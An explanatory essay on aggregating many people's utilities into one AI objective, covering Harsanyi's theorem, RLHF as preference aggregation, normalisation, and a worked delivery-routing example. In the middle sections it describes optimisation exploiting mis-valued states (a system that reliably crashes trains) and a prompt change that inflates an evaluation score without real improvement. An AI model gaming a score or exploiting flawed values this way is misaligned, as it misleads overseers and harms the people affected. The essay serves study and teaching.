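# What goes wrong when an AI objective is a weighted sum of many people's interests

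## What the objective adds up, with a worked example

An AI system often makes decisions that affect many people. A routing program chooses whose street the vans drive down, an allocation program helps a hospital choose who gets the next kidney, and a chatbot answers millions of users with habits from a single training process. The people affected want different things, so the system's builders need a rule that combines their interests into one number for the software to maximise. Social choice theory, a field on the border of economics and political theory, studies such rules. AI researchers keep returning to a very simple one, which multiplies each person's utility function by a weight and adds the results.

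In symbols, the weighted sum is

W(x) = w1·u1(x) + w2·u2(x) + ... + wn·un(x)

where x is an outcome the system could bring about, ui(x) is the utility of that outcome for person i, and wi is the weight on that person. Somebody has to fill in every one of these symbols before the software can run.

Somebody first has to decide who the n people are. They form the stakeholder set, and anyone outside it has no effect on the total, however much the outcome hurts them. Each person then needs a utility function, which represents numerically either how good outcomes are for that person or how strongly the person prefers them. These can differ, for example when a smoker strongly prefers to have a cigarette that is bad for them. The functions also need a common unit, so that one point for Ann is as large a gain as one point for Ben. Without one, the total is meaningless, like the sum of a Celsius temperature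 and a Fahrenheit one. The weights set how much each person's points count. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) writes them as shares that add up to 1, and justifies the weighted sum by a 1955 theorem of the economist John Harsanyi.

The formula leaves out two things that matter in practice. Nobody can observe a utility directly, so the numbers come from data such as ratings, choices or people's own reports, and the data can be wrong. The software also has to search for the outcome with the highest total, and it can only compare the options it finds.

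### One hundred residents and three delivery plans

In this example, an AI system routes parcel deliveries for a neighbourhood of 100 residents. Each resident starts with a utility of 20, where utility measures how good the outcome is for that resident. One point means the same for everyone, and every weight is 1. The system has three options. Option A sends all the delivery traffic down one street, which speeds up deliveries for 90 people and makes life much worse for the 10 who live on that street. Option B spreads the vans over shared routes. Option C changes nothing.

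| Option | Each of the 90 | Each of the 10 | Change in total | Total | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: one street | +2 (to 22) | −12 (to 8) | +60 | 2,060 | 20.6 |
| B: shared routes | +1 (to 21) | −5 (to 15) | +40 | 2,040 | 20.4 |
| C: no change | 0 (stays at 20) | 0 (stays at 20) | 0 | 2,000 | 20.0 |

Under A, the gains come to 90 × 2 = 180 and the losses to 10 × 12 = 120, which leaves +60. Under B, the gains come to 90 and the losses to 50, which leaves +40. So A has the higher equal-weight sum. Adding up levels instead of changes gives the same ranking, because the starting points add the same 2,000 to every row.

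A beats B by 20 points, but a small change in the weights can reverse that. If each of the ten people on the busy street has a weight of w and everyone else has a weight of 1, option A scores 180 − 120w and option B scores 90 − 50w. A wins until w reaches 9/7, or about 1.29, and B wins from there up to 1.8. Above 1.8, both scores are negative, so the best plan is to leave the vans alone.

Changing the common unit can have the same effect, even if the weights stay the same. Suppose the clerk who records the ten residents' utilities uses a scale with twice as many points, so that −12 becomes −24 and −5 becomes −10. A's total drops to −60, B's drops to −10, and C wins, although nothing has changed for the residents. Doubling the scale is arithmetically the same as giving each of the ten a weight of 2, so one can't tell from the formula alone whether a person counts for more or is only measured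 on a finer scale.

Changing the list of people can also change the result. Fifteen shopkeepers work on the busy street but live elsewhere, and each would lose 2 points under A and nothing under B. Adding them lowers A's total to +30, so B wins with +40. The utilities may also be wrong. If the ten lose 15 points each rather than 12, A's total is again only +30.

Suppose the system relies on residents' own reports, and nobody can claim to end up below zero. Three of the ten each say they would lose all 20 of their points under option A, instead of 12. That lowers A's total by 24 points, so B wins by 4.

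### The total and the average

Some authors maximise average utility instead of the sum. If the same people exist under every option, the ranking is the same, because the average is the sum divided by n, and dividing every total by the same positive number doesn't change their order. The average is also a weighted sum in which every person has the weight 1/n.

The choice between total and average utility matters once an option changes how many people there are. Suppose a fourth plan left all hundred residents at 20 and brought in 20 newcomers at utility 10. The total would rise from 2,000 to 2,200, while the average would fall from 20 to about 18.3. A plan that brought in very contented newcomers would raise both, so the system could score well without doing anything for the people already there. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an early book on mathematical objectives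 for AI, prevents this by counting the people who exist when the system starts choosing, rather than those in the future it is evaluating, so the system gains nothing by creating people who are easy to please.

### From many people's choices to one reward

Developers bring people's preferences into chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), not normally through a formula with a term for each user. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already respond to questions. They then collect people's preferences between its answers, typically by showing someone two answers and recording which one they prefer, and use these choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a single score. Finally, they have the language model produce answers, score them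 with the reward model, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced the InstructGPT models, brought RLHF early recognition. Human labelers preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which is more than a hundred times larger. As Lambert says, RLHF is now only one part of what follows a model's initial training on text. Another part rewards models for answers that a program can check.

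The objective combines many people's choices into one score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard procedure treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable. If two of them disagree, the procedure counts the disagreement as noise around a shared truth, though they may well want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the result as the utility function of a "mythical user", an imaginary person whose tastes would best explain everyone's choices. The people making those choices may not be the ones who will live with the system. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that a reward model trained on the pooled choices of an unrepresentative group of contractors still combines preferences by an implicit rule, and that the result isn't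 society's preferences.

The fitted reward is not, in general, equivalent to the weighted sum, but much recent research judges RLHF against that sum, usually in the form of an average. Gölz and colleagues let each user's utility for an answer run from 0 to 1 and aim to maximize the average across users. They call this a minimal requirement and ask how far the usual training methods fall short of it. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, also want to recover "population-average utility", which they call a canonical measure of social welfare, and they find that standard reward learning fails to recover it when users differ systematically. Their model gives one reference alternative a utility of 0 for every user, as the delivery example does with option C. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, also take average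 utility as the natural goal, but allow the system to give different people different answers.

That last change can make a large difference. Brodkey and colleagues give the example of two equally common types of user and two possible answers, where each type gets utility 1 from its favourite answer and 0 from the other. If everyone has to get the same answer, or the same random mixture of the two, the average utility is one half. If the system can tell the types apart and give each its favourite, the average is 1. The average rises because the system has more options, while the users and the formula stay the same.

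Hibbard made an early proposal for writing the objective down explicitly. The system first learns a detailed model of human society. To evaluate a possible future, it asks a simulated version of each person on the designers' list to explore that future and rate it between 0 and 1, then averages the ratings. Hibbard admits that "no rigorous basis exists" for simply adding such numbers. He combines them anyway because a powerful system that could take in only one person's values would make that person a dictator. That is a good reason to have some rule for combining people's values, but it doesn't show that the rule should be addition.

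### What a stronger search does to the answer

With three delivery plans, a person can check whether the highest-scoring one makes sense. A capable system would search through millions of plans until it found the one that scores highest.

One reason to expect extreme answers lies in the adding itself. Suppose the system may use option A on some days and B on the others, and that utilities average out over the days. If it uses A on a fraction p of days, the total change is 60p + 40(1 − p). Half and half gives 50, which is worse than 60, and the best p is exactly 1. The ten people on the busy street would get some relief from every day of B, but the sum never favours a compromise, even if A leads by a hair. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a general version for AI models that repeatedly choose between two actions, on the assumption that each person's utility is a linear function of the features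 of those actions. The set of achievable effects on people then has flat sides and corners, and the model with the highest weighted sum sits on the boundary, normally at a corner, where it takes the higher-scoring action every single time. (A real model may only get close to the corner, since reaching it exactly would take infinitely large parameters.)

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimiser as a process that puts more and more probability on the highest-valued states as its power k grows. One of its examples multiplies the starting probability of each state by e^(k × value) and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the delivery example, the average gains from plans A, B and C are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If all three plans are equally likely at the start, the probabilities at k = 1 are about 42% for A, 35% for B and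 23% for C. At k = 10 they are about 88%, 12% and 0.2%. At k = 50, A's lead over B of 0.2 points per person is enough to give it more than 99.99% of the probability.

The ideal result of RLHF has the same mathematical form, with the reward as the value and the original model supplying the starting probabilities. The standard objective penalizes drifting away from the original model, and the strength of that penalty sets k. Halpern and colleagues therefore warn that a mistake in combining people's preferences that looks minor in the reward model can become a large one in the finished system.

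This works only if the numbers are right. Suppose the survey behind the residents' utilities covered only daytime traffic. One of the millions of plans sends every van at three in the morning. Everyone's recorded gain is 2 points, for a total of +200, which easily beats option A. But everyone also loses 3 points' worth of sleep, so the true total is −100 and the neighbourhood would have been better off with no change. This gap in the data was harmless with only three options. A search over millions of plans is likely to find this one, because the missing sleep data is what makes it score so well.

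Cross and colleagues give a railway example of the same problem. A system controls two switches, which makes four possible states. People value three of them at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, in which two trains crash, at 0. The system has learned the first three values perfectly but values the crash at 1.0. Its values match people's in three of the four states, yet the more powerful it gets, the more reliably it crashes the trains. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, a test that lets through even one wrongly valued state can let through a system of this kind. This worst-case theorem shows that such a value function could pass the test, but not how likely training is to produce one.

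There is some evidence that it isn't only a worst case. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an experiment by Wahi in which a prompt change raised a "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking the right vocabulary, without making the system more precise at identifying defects. The paper also argues that a flawed score doesn't always make a stronger search harmful. For example, if a score is too high by the same amount for every answer, generating many answers and keeping the top-scoring one works exactly as well as it would with the true score.

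The sum behaves the same way. Adding 5 points to one resident's utility under all three delivery plans leaves A ahead of B by 20, but adding 5 points to each of five residents' utilities under plan B alone makes B win, 65 to 60.

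## Harsanyi's argument for a weighted sum and what it leaves open

In the first half of the twentieth century, many economists stopped adding people's utilities because nobody could say how to measure them or compare them between people. John Harsanyi (1955) accepted this criticism in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. But he proved that if choices between gambles meet a few conditions, any social ranking must take the form of a weighted sum of people's utilities.

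The utilities in his theorem are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which are derived from choices between lotteries. Suppose Ann likes bananas best, coconuts least, and apples in between. Assign a banana a utility of 1 and a coconut a utility of 0. If she would give up a certain apple for a lottery between a banana and a coconut only when the chance of the banana is at least 60%, then an apple has a utility of 0.6. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. Setting the coconut at 10 and the banana at 30 would put the apple at 22 and describe the same preferences.

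Harsanyi's first premise is that each person ranks lotteries according to the axioms of expected utility theory. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list four. The person can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and the comparisons never run in a circle (transitivity). Mixing the same chance of a third lottery into both doesn't change which is better (independence). No outcome is so good or so bad that even a tiny chance of it decides the comparison (continuity). The second premise is that the social ranking, here the AI system's, obeys the same axioms. The third is Pareto indifference: if everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the system. It follows that the system's utility equals w1·u1 + ... + wn·un, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

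### Why the premises force addition

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof for two people that needs almost no mathematics. Ann and Ben both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let the social utility be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts, and compare two lotteries that each turn on one coin toss:

- Heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a strawberry. Tails gives them both coconuts.
- Heads gives Ann an apple and Ben a coconut. Tails gives Ann a coconut and Ben a strawberry.

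Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut in both lotteries, and Ben has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut in both. Neither of them cares which lottery they face, so by Pareto indifference the system can't care either, and the two lotteries have the same expected social utility. Since two coconuts count for 0, this means that

W(apple, strawberry) = W(apple, coconut) + W(coconut, strawberry)

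which is the addition that Harsanyi was after. The weights come in next. Fix Ben's fruit as a coconut. Ann is indifferent between a certain apple and a 60% chance of a banana, and Ben is unaffected, so W(apple, coconut) is 0.6 times W(banana, coconut). That last number is Ann's weight. If it is 0.7, Ben's weight is 0.3 (the two have to add up to 1, the value of two bananas). If Ben's utility for a strawberry is 0.5, the social utility of an apple for Ann and a strawberry for Ben is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.57.

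The proof doesn't determine the 0.7. Pareto indifference doesn't even make the weights positive, since a system that gave Ben a weight of −1 would still be indifferent whenever every person was. Ruling out negative weights requires the stronger condition that an option at least as good for everyone ranks at least as high. Making every weight positive also requires that the option rank strictly higher if it is better for somebody. Harsanyi suggested a condition of this strong kind in a footnote to his 1955 article.

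Equal weights require further assumptions. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, points out that the utilities in the theorem come from each person's choices separately, so they have no common unit. One can always write the result as an unweighted sum by multiplying each person's utilities by their weight, but this changes only the notation. Meaningfully equal weights first require a common scale, which normalisation rules try to supply, and then an anonymity condition, under which swapping two people's utilities leaves the ranking unchanged. Weymark (1991), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, accordingly describes Harsanyi's results as foundations for "weighted utilitarian" rules.

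In the delivery example, the weight on the ten people on the busy street determines which of the three plans the system picks. The system can pick any of the three and still satisfy all of Harsanyi's premises, including strong Pareto.

One reply is that the missing comparison is itself an ethical judgment. In a comment on an online forum, Jake Nebel quotes the philosopher John Broome's view that quantities of a person's good get their meaning from how much they count towards the general good. On that view, one can't measure Ann's gain and Ben's loss first and weigh them afterwards, because deciding which matters more is part of measuring them. Nebel disagrees and prefers an independent way of comparing people's good. Either way, the theorem doesn't give an engineer a number for Ben.

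### How AI writers use the theorem

Aouad and colleagues cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify aiming at average utility. But an average requires equal weights and a common scale, and the theorem doesn't establish either. The utilities in their model are also inferred from how consistently a user picks one answer over another. A gap of 1 point means the user picks the better answer about 73% of the time. Applying the theorem to these utilities requires assuming that they match the ones the same users would reveal by choosing between lotteries.

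*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further and argues that an AI that doesn't maximise a weighted sum can make a choice that is bad for everyone in the population. (CEV is "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal that a powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.) The post assumes that every person and the AI maximise expected utility, that the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, and that everyone agrees on at least one pair of options. It concludes that readers who dislike sums because of utility monsters should learn to accept them.

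Harsanyi's argument gives some reason not to add a term for equality to the objective. Suppose two residents face a choice between a safe plan that gives each a utility of 4.5 and a coin toss that gives one 10 and the other 0. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, so they already account for any dislike of risk, and both residents prefer the toss, which has an expected utility of 5 for each. If the system maximises the total minus one fifth of the gap between their utilities, the safe plan scores 9 and the toss scores 10 − 2 = 8, so the system chooses the safe plan against both residents' preference.

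An egalitarian can answer that the residents agree only because neither knows how the coin will land. Even before the toss, it is certain that one of them will end up with nothing and wish the system had chosen the safe plan. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argued along these lines in a 2013 paper, "Decide as you would with full information!". The egalitarian therefore rejects the Pareto principle for lotteries but can keep it for outcomes that are certain. The LessWrong post's view that any breach of unanimity is absurd is much easier to accept for certain outcomes than for lotteries.

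### Does the sum add up welfare?

Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised a different objection to the theorem. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility represents how someone chooses under risk, and it need not measure how well that person's life goes. If it doesn't, the sum of people's utilities doesn't measure their total well-being.

The delivery example shows how much can depend on this. The residents' points in that example (22 or 8 under option A, 21 or 15 under B) measure how good an outcome is for them. Suppose all the residents are cautious about gambles, so that each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their points.

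| Option | Sum of welfare | Sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: one street | 2,060 | 450.4 |
| B: shared routes | 2,040 | 451.2 |
| C: no change | 2,000 | 447.2 |

A classical utilitarian, who adds up welfare, picks A, while Harsanyi's theorem with equal weights gives B. Weymark also noted that the choice of scale is a convention. The ranking in the right-hand column can be written as a plain sum of the residents' von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities or as a sum of the square roots of their welfare, which favours the badly off. The order of the options is the same either way.

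Sen also objected that the theorem applies to one fixed set of preferences, so it doesn't require the weights to stay the same when somebody's preferences change. The economist Philippe Mongin (1994) took up this objection and set out to prove a version that covers many possible sets of preferences. A system that keeps updating its model of its users would need something like that version, or a change in a user's tastes could change how much that user counts without anyone noticing.

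Harsanyi never accepted the distinction between the two kinds of utility. He replied that if we choose policies by adding up people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, refusing to call those utilities welfare is just a "camouflage operation". Greaves thinks he missed Sen's point, but for a good reason. She argues that before decision theory, words such as "well-being" didn't pick out any exact quantity. People could say that one life was better than another, but there was no settled fact about whether one improvement was exactly twice as large as another. Choices under risk offer one way to make such words precise, and she thinks Harsanyi was entitled to use that method. Sen, by contrast, thought we can judge the size of welfare gains by introspection.

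Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, tried to settle the matter with a proof. They start with a classical utilitarian who ranks certain outcomes by adding up welfare, with no thought of risk. They then suppose that this person can extend the ranking to lotteries while respecting both the expected-utility axioms and the Pareto principle. By Harsanyi's theorem, the extended ranking is a weighted sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, and it has to agree with the sum of welfare on certain outcomes. Moving one point of welfare from Ann to Ben never changes the total, so Ann's loss of weighted utility must always equal Ben's gain, wherever the two of them start. Only straight-line functions behave like that. So each person's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility must be a straight-line function of their welfare, and anyone else who accepts Harsanyi's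 premises must rank outcomes by some weighted sum of welfare. (The proof also needs continuity and enough variety in what different people want.)

I think the proof mostly relocates the dispute.

Its key assumption is that the extension to lotteries exists. It doesn't for the cautious residents above, because the table's two columns rank A and B differently. A classical utilitarian who keeps adding up their welfare can't always both maximise the expected total and respect the residents' unanimous preferences. Suppose every resident can choose between a certain 4 points and a coin toss between 10 and 0. All of them take the 4, since √4 = 2 and half of √10 is about 1.6. A system that maximises expected total welfare makes them all toss the coin, because the toss gives each of them 5 points on average.

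### One kidney and two patients

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond attacked a different premise with an example in which two people have equal claims to one indivisible good. Suppose Ann and Ben both need the only available kidney, and each has a utility of 1 with it and 0 without it. With equal weights, giving it to Ann, giving it to Ben, and tossing a coin all score 1. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives both of them a chance.

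The independence axiom forbids preferring the coin toss. If giving the kidney to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Ben, then tossing a coin between them is exactly as good as giving it to either one outright. If organising the toss cut the chance of a successful transplant by 1%, the toss would score 0.99 against 1 for either direct choice, and the system would give the kidney to whichever patient its tie-breaking rule favoured.

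Harsanyi replied in a 1975 article that welfare economists have no "special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the article's title. He held that people who decide for others have, if anything, a stricter duty to choose rationally than people who decide for themselves. A related argument is that if Ann wins the toss, the choice is again between giving her the kidney and tossing a coin, so someone who always prefers the toss would toss again and never operate. Diamond's defenders can say that the second situation is different because Ben has now had his chance.

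One can also keep the independence axiom and count fairness as part of the outcomes. Losing a fair toss may be less bad for Ben than never being considered. If having had a fair chance is worth 0.1 to the loser, the toss scores highest, at 1.1, without violating any axiom. But someone then has to include the 0.1 in the utility data, and anyone free to redescribe outcomes this way can make almost any choice consistent with independence.

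A commenter on the LessWrong post described a similar case involving bargaining. One agent wants the universe full of paperclips, another wants it full of staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. An AI that is certain to make paperclips leaves the staple-lover worse off than fighting would, and one that is certain to make staples does the same to the paperclip-lover. Both agents do better with a 50–50 lottery than by fighting. Another participant suggested that the agents toss a coin first and then build an ordinary expected-utility maximiser for the winner. The commenter agreed that this technically works, but objected that the resulting AI embodies only the winner's preferences.

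### When people disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's lotteries have probabilities that everyone accepts, but in practice people often disagree about probabilities. Suppose Ann thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 90% and Ben thinks it is 10%. Under a proposed plan, Ann gains 10 points and Ben loses 12 if it rains, while Ben gains 10 and Ann loses 12 if it stays dry. Each expects to gain 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 12 = 7.8 points, so both favour the plan. But the total is −2 whether or not it rains, so a system with equal weights rejects the plan whatever probability it assigns to rain.

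To approve the plan, the system would have to favour the same person in both its weights and its beliefs. Mongin proved a stronger result for a rich enough set of options, which *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) recounts. Suppose that no person's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', and that no person's tastes are either. Then a system that forms its own expected utilities and respects unanimity must copy one person's beliefs and one person's tastes.

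The usual response is to respect unanimity only where people agree about the probabilities. Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont defended the underlying idea that people have authority over their own tastes but not over the facts. The LessWrong post made a similar suggestion, that the AI should go by what people would want if they knew the probabilities as well as it did. Ann and Ben's plan then loses its unanimous support, since no shared forecast makes it attractive to both of them. This is reasonable if the AI forecasts better than they do, but it also gives the AI's designers a lot of control over whose agreement counts.

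Andrew Critch took the other path in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017), and then with Nishant Desai and Stuart Russell in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (2018). They keep the requirement that no alternative policy be better for one person and no worse for anyone else, with each person judging by their own beliefs, and give up fixed weights. A policy of this kind maximises a weighted sum in which each person's expected utility uses that person's own probabilities. Since each possible observation contributes to Ann's expectation in proportion to the probability she gave it, her effective weight afterwards is

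starting weight × the probability she had given to what happened

If Ann and Ben each start with a weight of one half, rain changes Ann's weight to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Ben's to 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, so she counts nine times as much as he does. A dry day would have made the ratio 9 to 1 in Ben's favour. If they make the same forecasts for a second day, independently of the first, and it rains again, the ratio becomes 81 to 1 in Ann's favour.

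Both of them would agree to this beforehand, because each expects to end up with 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the total weight, while a fixed split would give each only 0.5. They are betting their influence over the system on the weather. But influence then depends on forecasting skill, even on questions unrelated to the forecast. Suppose the ten people on the busy street had given rain 90% and their 90 neighbours had given it 10%. After one wet day, each of the ten counts nine times as much as a neighbour, far above the 1.8 at which the system stops rerouting the vans, though nobody's interest in the traffic has changed. This seems acceptable as a bargain between well-informed parties, but it is hard to defend to someone who lost their influence because they had poor access to information.

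### Preferences with gaps

Each person can have a single utility number only if their preferences are complete. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people often hold values they can't reduce to one scale, and that a rational agent doesn't have to reduce them. They suggest representing such preferences with several numbers or a range instead of a single number.

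Suppose the ten residents can't say exactly how bad option A is for them, because it sets quiet against family life and they have no fixed exchange rate between the two. Any loss from 10 to 15 points each is a fair description. Option B still takes 5 points from each of them. The total for A then ranges from +30 to +80, while B stays at +40. Both are better than leaving things alone, but A and B can't be ranked against each other. More survey data wouldn't help, because the residents have no precise number to report. An engineer who enters 12 anyway is choosing between A and B for them.

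In the LessWrong discussion, the post's author answered worries about irrational preferences by saying that he saw no way to aggregate preferences without modelling people as having coherent ones underneath. A system has to pick some plan, but it can choose between A and B by asking the residents or by following a rule they have agreed on. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour negotiated standards of this sort over maximising anyone's aggregate preferences.

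### If unanimity holds only roughly

No real system will respect unanimity perfectly, but Nascimento proves that Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately when the lapses are small. Let ε be the largest amount, on the system's own utility scale, by which it may prefer y to x when everybody likes x at least as much as y. Then some weighted sum with no negative weights is within ε/2 of the system's utility function for every option. For example, if the system's scale runs from 0 to 100 and it never overrules a unanimous view by more than 4 points, some weighted sum matches its utilities to within 2 points everywhere. The bound is ε/2 rather than ε because the difference between the utility function and the weighted sum varies by at most ε, and adding a constant to the sum can center that difference on zero.

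A system that picks the option it rates highest therefore falls at most ε short of the best value of that weighted sum, because it can overrate its own choice by at most ε/2 and underrate the best one by at most ε/2. This holds however hard the system searches, as long as the limit of ε covers every option the search can reach.

That proviso is hard to meet. The daytime-only traffic survey led the system to score the 3 a.m. delivery plan at +200, although all hundred residents would have preferred no change, which scores 0. So ε is at least 200, and the theorem allows the system to be up to 100 points away from every weighted sum of the residents' actual preferences. Nascimento also keeps the expected-utility axioms for both the people and the system, so the result doesn't apply if Diamond is right about the coin toss or if the residents' preferences have gaps. The bound also doesn't help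 in choosing the weights, because rescaling anyone's utilities leaves it unchanged.

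## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

The unit of a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is arbitrary, so two people's functions don't show which of them has the stronger preference. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, a philosophy paper about rules for rescaling utilities, gives the example of one person who prefers coffee to tea and another who prefers beer to vodka. Their utility functions alone can't make it true that the first preference is twice as strong as the second.

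A weighted sum needs that kind of fact. The residents' points in the delivery example had a common unit only by assumption. Without that assumption, the system has only the information that the ten people on the busy street like option A least and option C most, and that B lies seven twelfths of the way up from A to C. It can record their losses as 12 under A and 5 under B, or multiply both numbers by any positive number.

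| Multiplier for the ten | A: one street | B: shared routes | C: no change | Highest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +60 | +40 | 0 | A |
| 1.5 | 0 | +15 | 0 | B |
| 2 | −60 | −10 | 0 | C |

All three rows describe the same hundred people with the same preferences. Asking the ten people more questions about which plans or lotteries they would choose can't help us choose between the rows, because their answers would be the same in all three.

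### Can anyone compare two people?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that no observation could settle how one person's satisfaction compares with another's. An economist can see what Ann and Ben choose, but neither those choices nor anyone's introspection shows whose satisfaction is greater. In a 1938 article, Robbins retold a story in which an official in India explained utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin, who objected that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he didn't think science could prove him wrong. He was willing to treat people as equally capable of satisfaction, but regarded this as an ethical assumption.

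Refusing to compare people's utilities limits how their preferences can be combined. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026), a paper on control systems that affect many people, describes Kenneth Arrow's theorem about rules that use only each person's ranking of the options. If there are at least three options, no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings, respect unanimity, rank any two options using only people's rankings of those two, and avoid making one person a dictator. Amartya Sen showed that a rule can meet these conditions if it can also use some comparisons of utility between people.

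Another objection to Robbins is that people compare each other's gains and losses every day. A nurse in an emergency department sees the patient with the crushed hand before the one with the sprained finger, and hardly anyone would call that an arbitrary convention. But the nurse only has to judge which patient is worse off. Everyday judgment is much less reliable for deciding whether the delivery system should count a loss on the busy street at 1, 1.5 or 2 times its recorded size.

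Harsanyi suggested getting such a number by imagining that you are about to become one of the people affected, with that person's tastes as well as their circumstances, and asking which gambles you would accept. Under option A, you might become a neighbour who gains 2 points or a street resident who loses 12. If you would accept A over no change only if the chance of becoming a street resident was below 1 in 7, the loss matters six times as much to you as the gain, which gives the first row of the table. If your limit is 1 in 10, the loss matters nine times as much, which gives the second row. A limit of 1 in 13 gives the third.

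Two people could do this exercise honestly and reach different limits. Harsanyi thought that better psychology would lead them to agree. He argued that Ann's reactions are caused by her biology and upbringing, so Ben would react the same way given the same causes. If two people are alike in everything observable, he thought, there is no reason to suppose a hidden difference in their capacity for satisfaction. The philosopher John Broome objected that the causes of a preference are not the things it is a preference for. Two people could know exactly what made Ann and Ben the way they are and still disagree about whose life they would rather have.

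Sen argued that we can sometimes compare total utility without an exact conversion rate between people. In his example, Nero plays the fiddle while Rome burns. We can be sure that the other Romans lost more than Nero gained without knowing precisely how to convert his pleasure into their suffering. Under this approach, which Sen called partial comparability, one option ranks above another only if it has the higher sum at every conversion rate that seems reasonable.

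Suppose the residents agree only that the multiplier for the ten lies between 1 and 1.4. Options A and B both beat C throughout that range, so the system can discard C, but it can't rank A against B because their order reverses at about 1.29. If the residents instead settle on a range from 1.3 to 1.7, B has the highest total throughout. A rough comparison can therefore be enough to choose an option, depending on where the range falls.

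### Money as the unit

Economists often measure gains and losses by what people would pay to get or avoid them. Suppose each of the 90 neighbours would pay $10 for a point. If the ten people on the busy street are poor and would pay only $5 to avoid losing a point, option A is worth $1,800 − $600 = $1,200 and option B is worth $650, so the vans go down the street. If the ten are rich and would pay $20, A is worth −$600 and B is worth −$100, so the street stays quiet. Each option reduces the ten people's well-being by the same amount whether they are rich or poor. But a dollar matters less to someone who has plenty of them, so a sum of dollars gives more weight to the preferences of the rich.

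In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks defended this kind of accounting by arguing that a positive total leaves enough money to compensate the losers. On the poor street, the neighbours could pay the ten a total of $600 and still come out $1,200 ahead. If they do pay, nobody is worse off, so there is no need to weigh one person's loss against another's gain. If they don't, the ten are left with the traffic and no compensation. One could also give a poor person's dollar more weight than a rich person's, but someone has to decide how much more, which brings back the comparison that money was supposed to avoid.

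*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) examines when a set of utility functions can be understood as measured in one common unit, and shows that a planner who satisfies conditions similar to Arrow's will then maximise their sum. "Money-metric" utilities, which express each household's welfare as an amount of money, don't share a common unit in this sense even though they are all in dollars, and the paper calls their sum incoherent. The paper also finds that the most widely studied ways of combining expected-utility preferences all amount to adding utilities, and differ only in the unit they implicitly choose.

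### From everyone's worst to everyone's best

A very common unit is the distance between a person's worst and best options. Range normalisation sets the worst to 0 and the best to 1 for everybody. Hibbard's proposal to average simulated people's ratings of the future comes close to this, since every rating must lie between 0 and 1.

In the delivery example, each neighbour now gives A a 1, B a 0.5 and C a 0. Each of the ten gives A a 0, B about 0.58 and C a 1. The totals are 90 for A, about 50.8 for B and 10 for C. The ten had six times as much at stake as their neighbours, and the new scale removes that difference. It would also give full weight to someone whose best and worst plans differed by a hundredth of a point, though someone with no preference would have no effect.

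*Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes different readings of a rule like this. It might be a factual claim that everyone's best and worst outcomes are equally far apart. It might be a way to treat people fairly whatever the facts are, for example by stopping someone with enormously strong preferences from deciding everything. Or it might be a practical agreement between people who think there are no such facts. The factual reading is false in the delivery example, where we know the ranges are 12 and 2. The fairness reading is more defensible, but the ten could reasonably ask why fairness requires the system to ignore how badly they would be hurt.

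The totals also depend on plans that nobody would choose. If we add option D, which closes the other streets to all vehicles, each of the 90 neighbours loses 18 points and the ten stay as they were. The neighbours' worst outcome is then 18 points below no change, so their scale has to cover 20 points instead of 2.

| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without option D | 90 | 50.8 | 10 | |
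| With option D | 90 | 91.3 | 91 | 10 |

B now wins, although D comes last and nobody's feelings about the other plans have changed. If D were 20 points worse for the neighbours instead of 18, C would win. Anyone who can add a very bad option to the list can therefore shrink the differences that other people see between the ordinary options.

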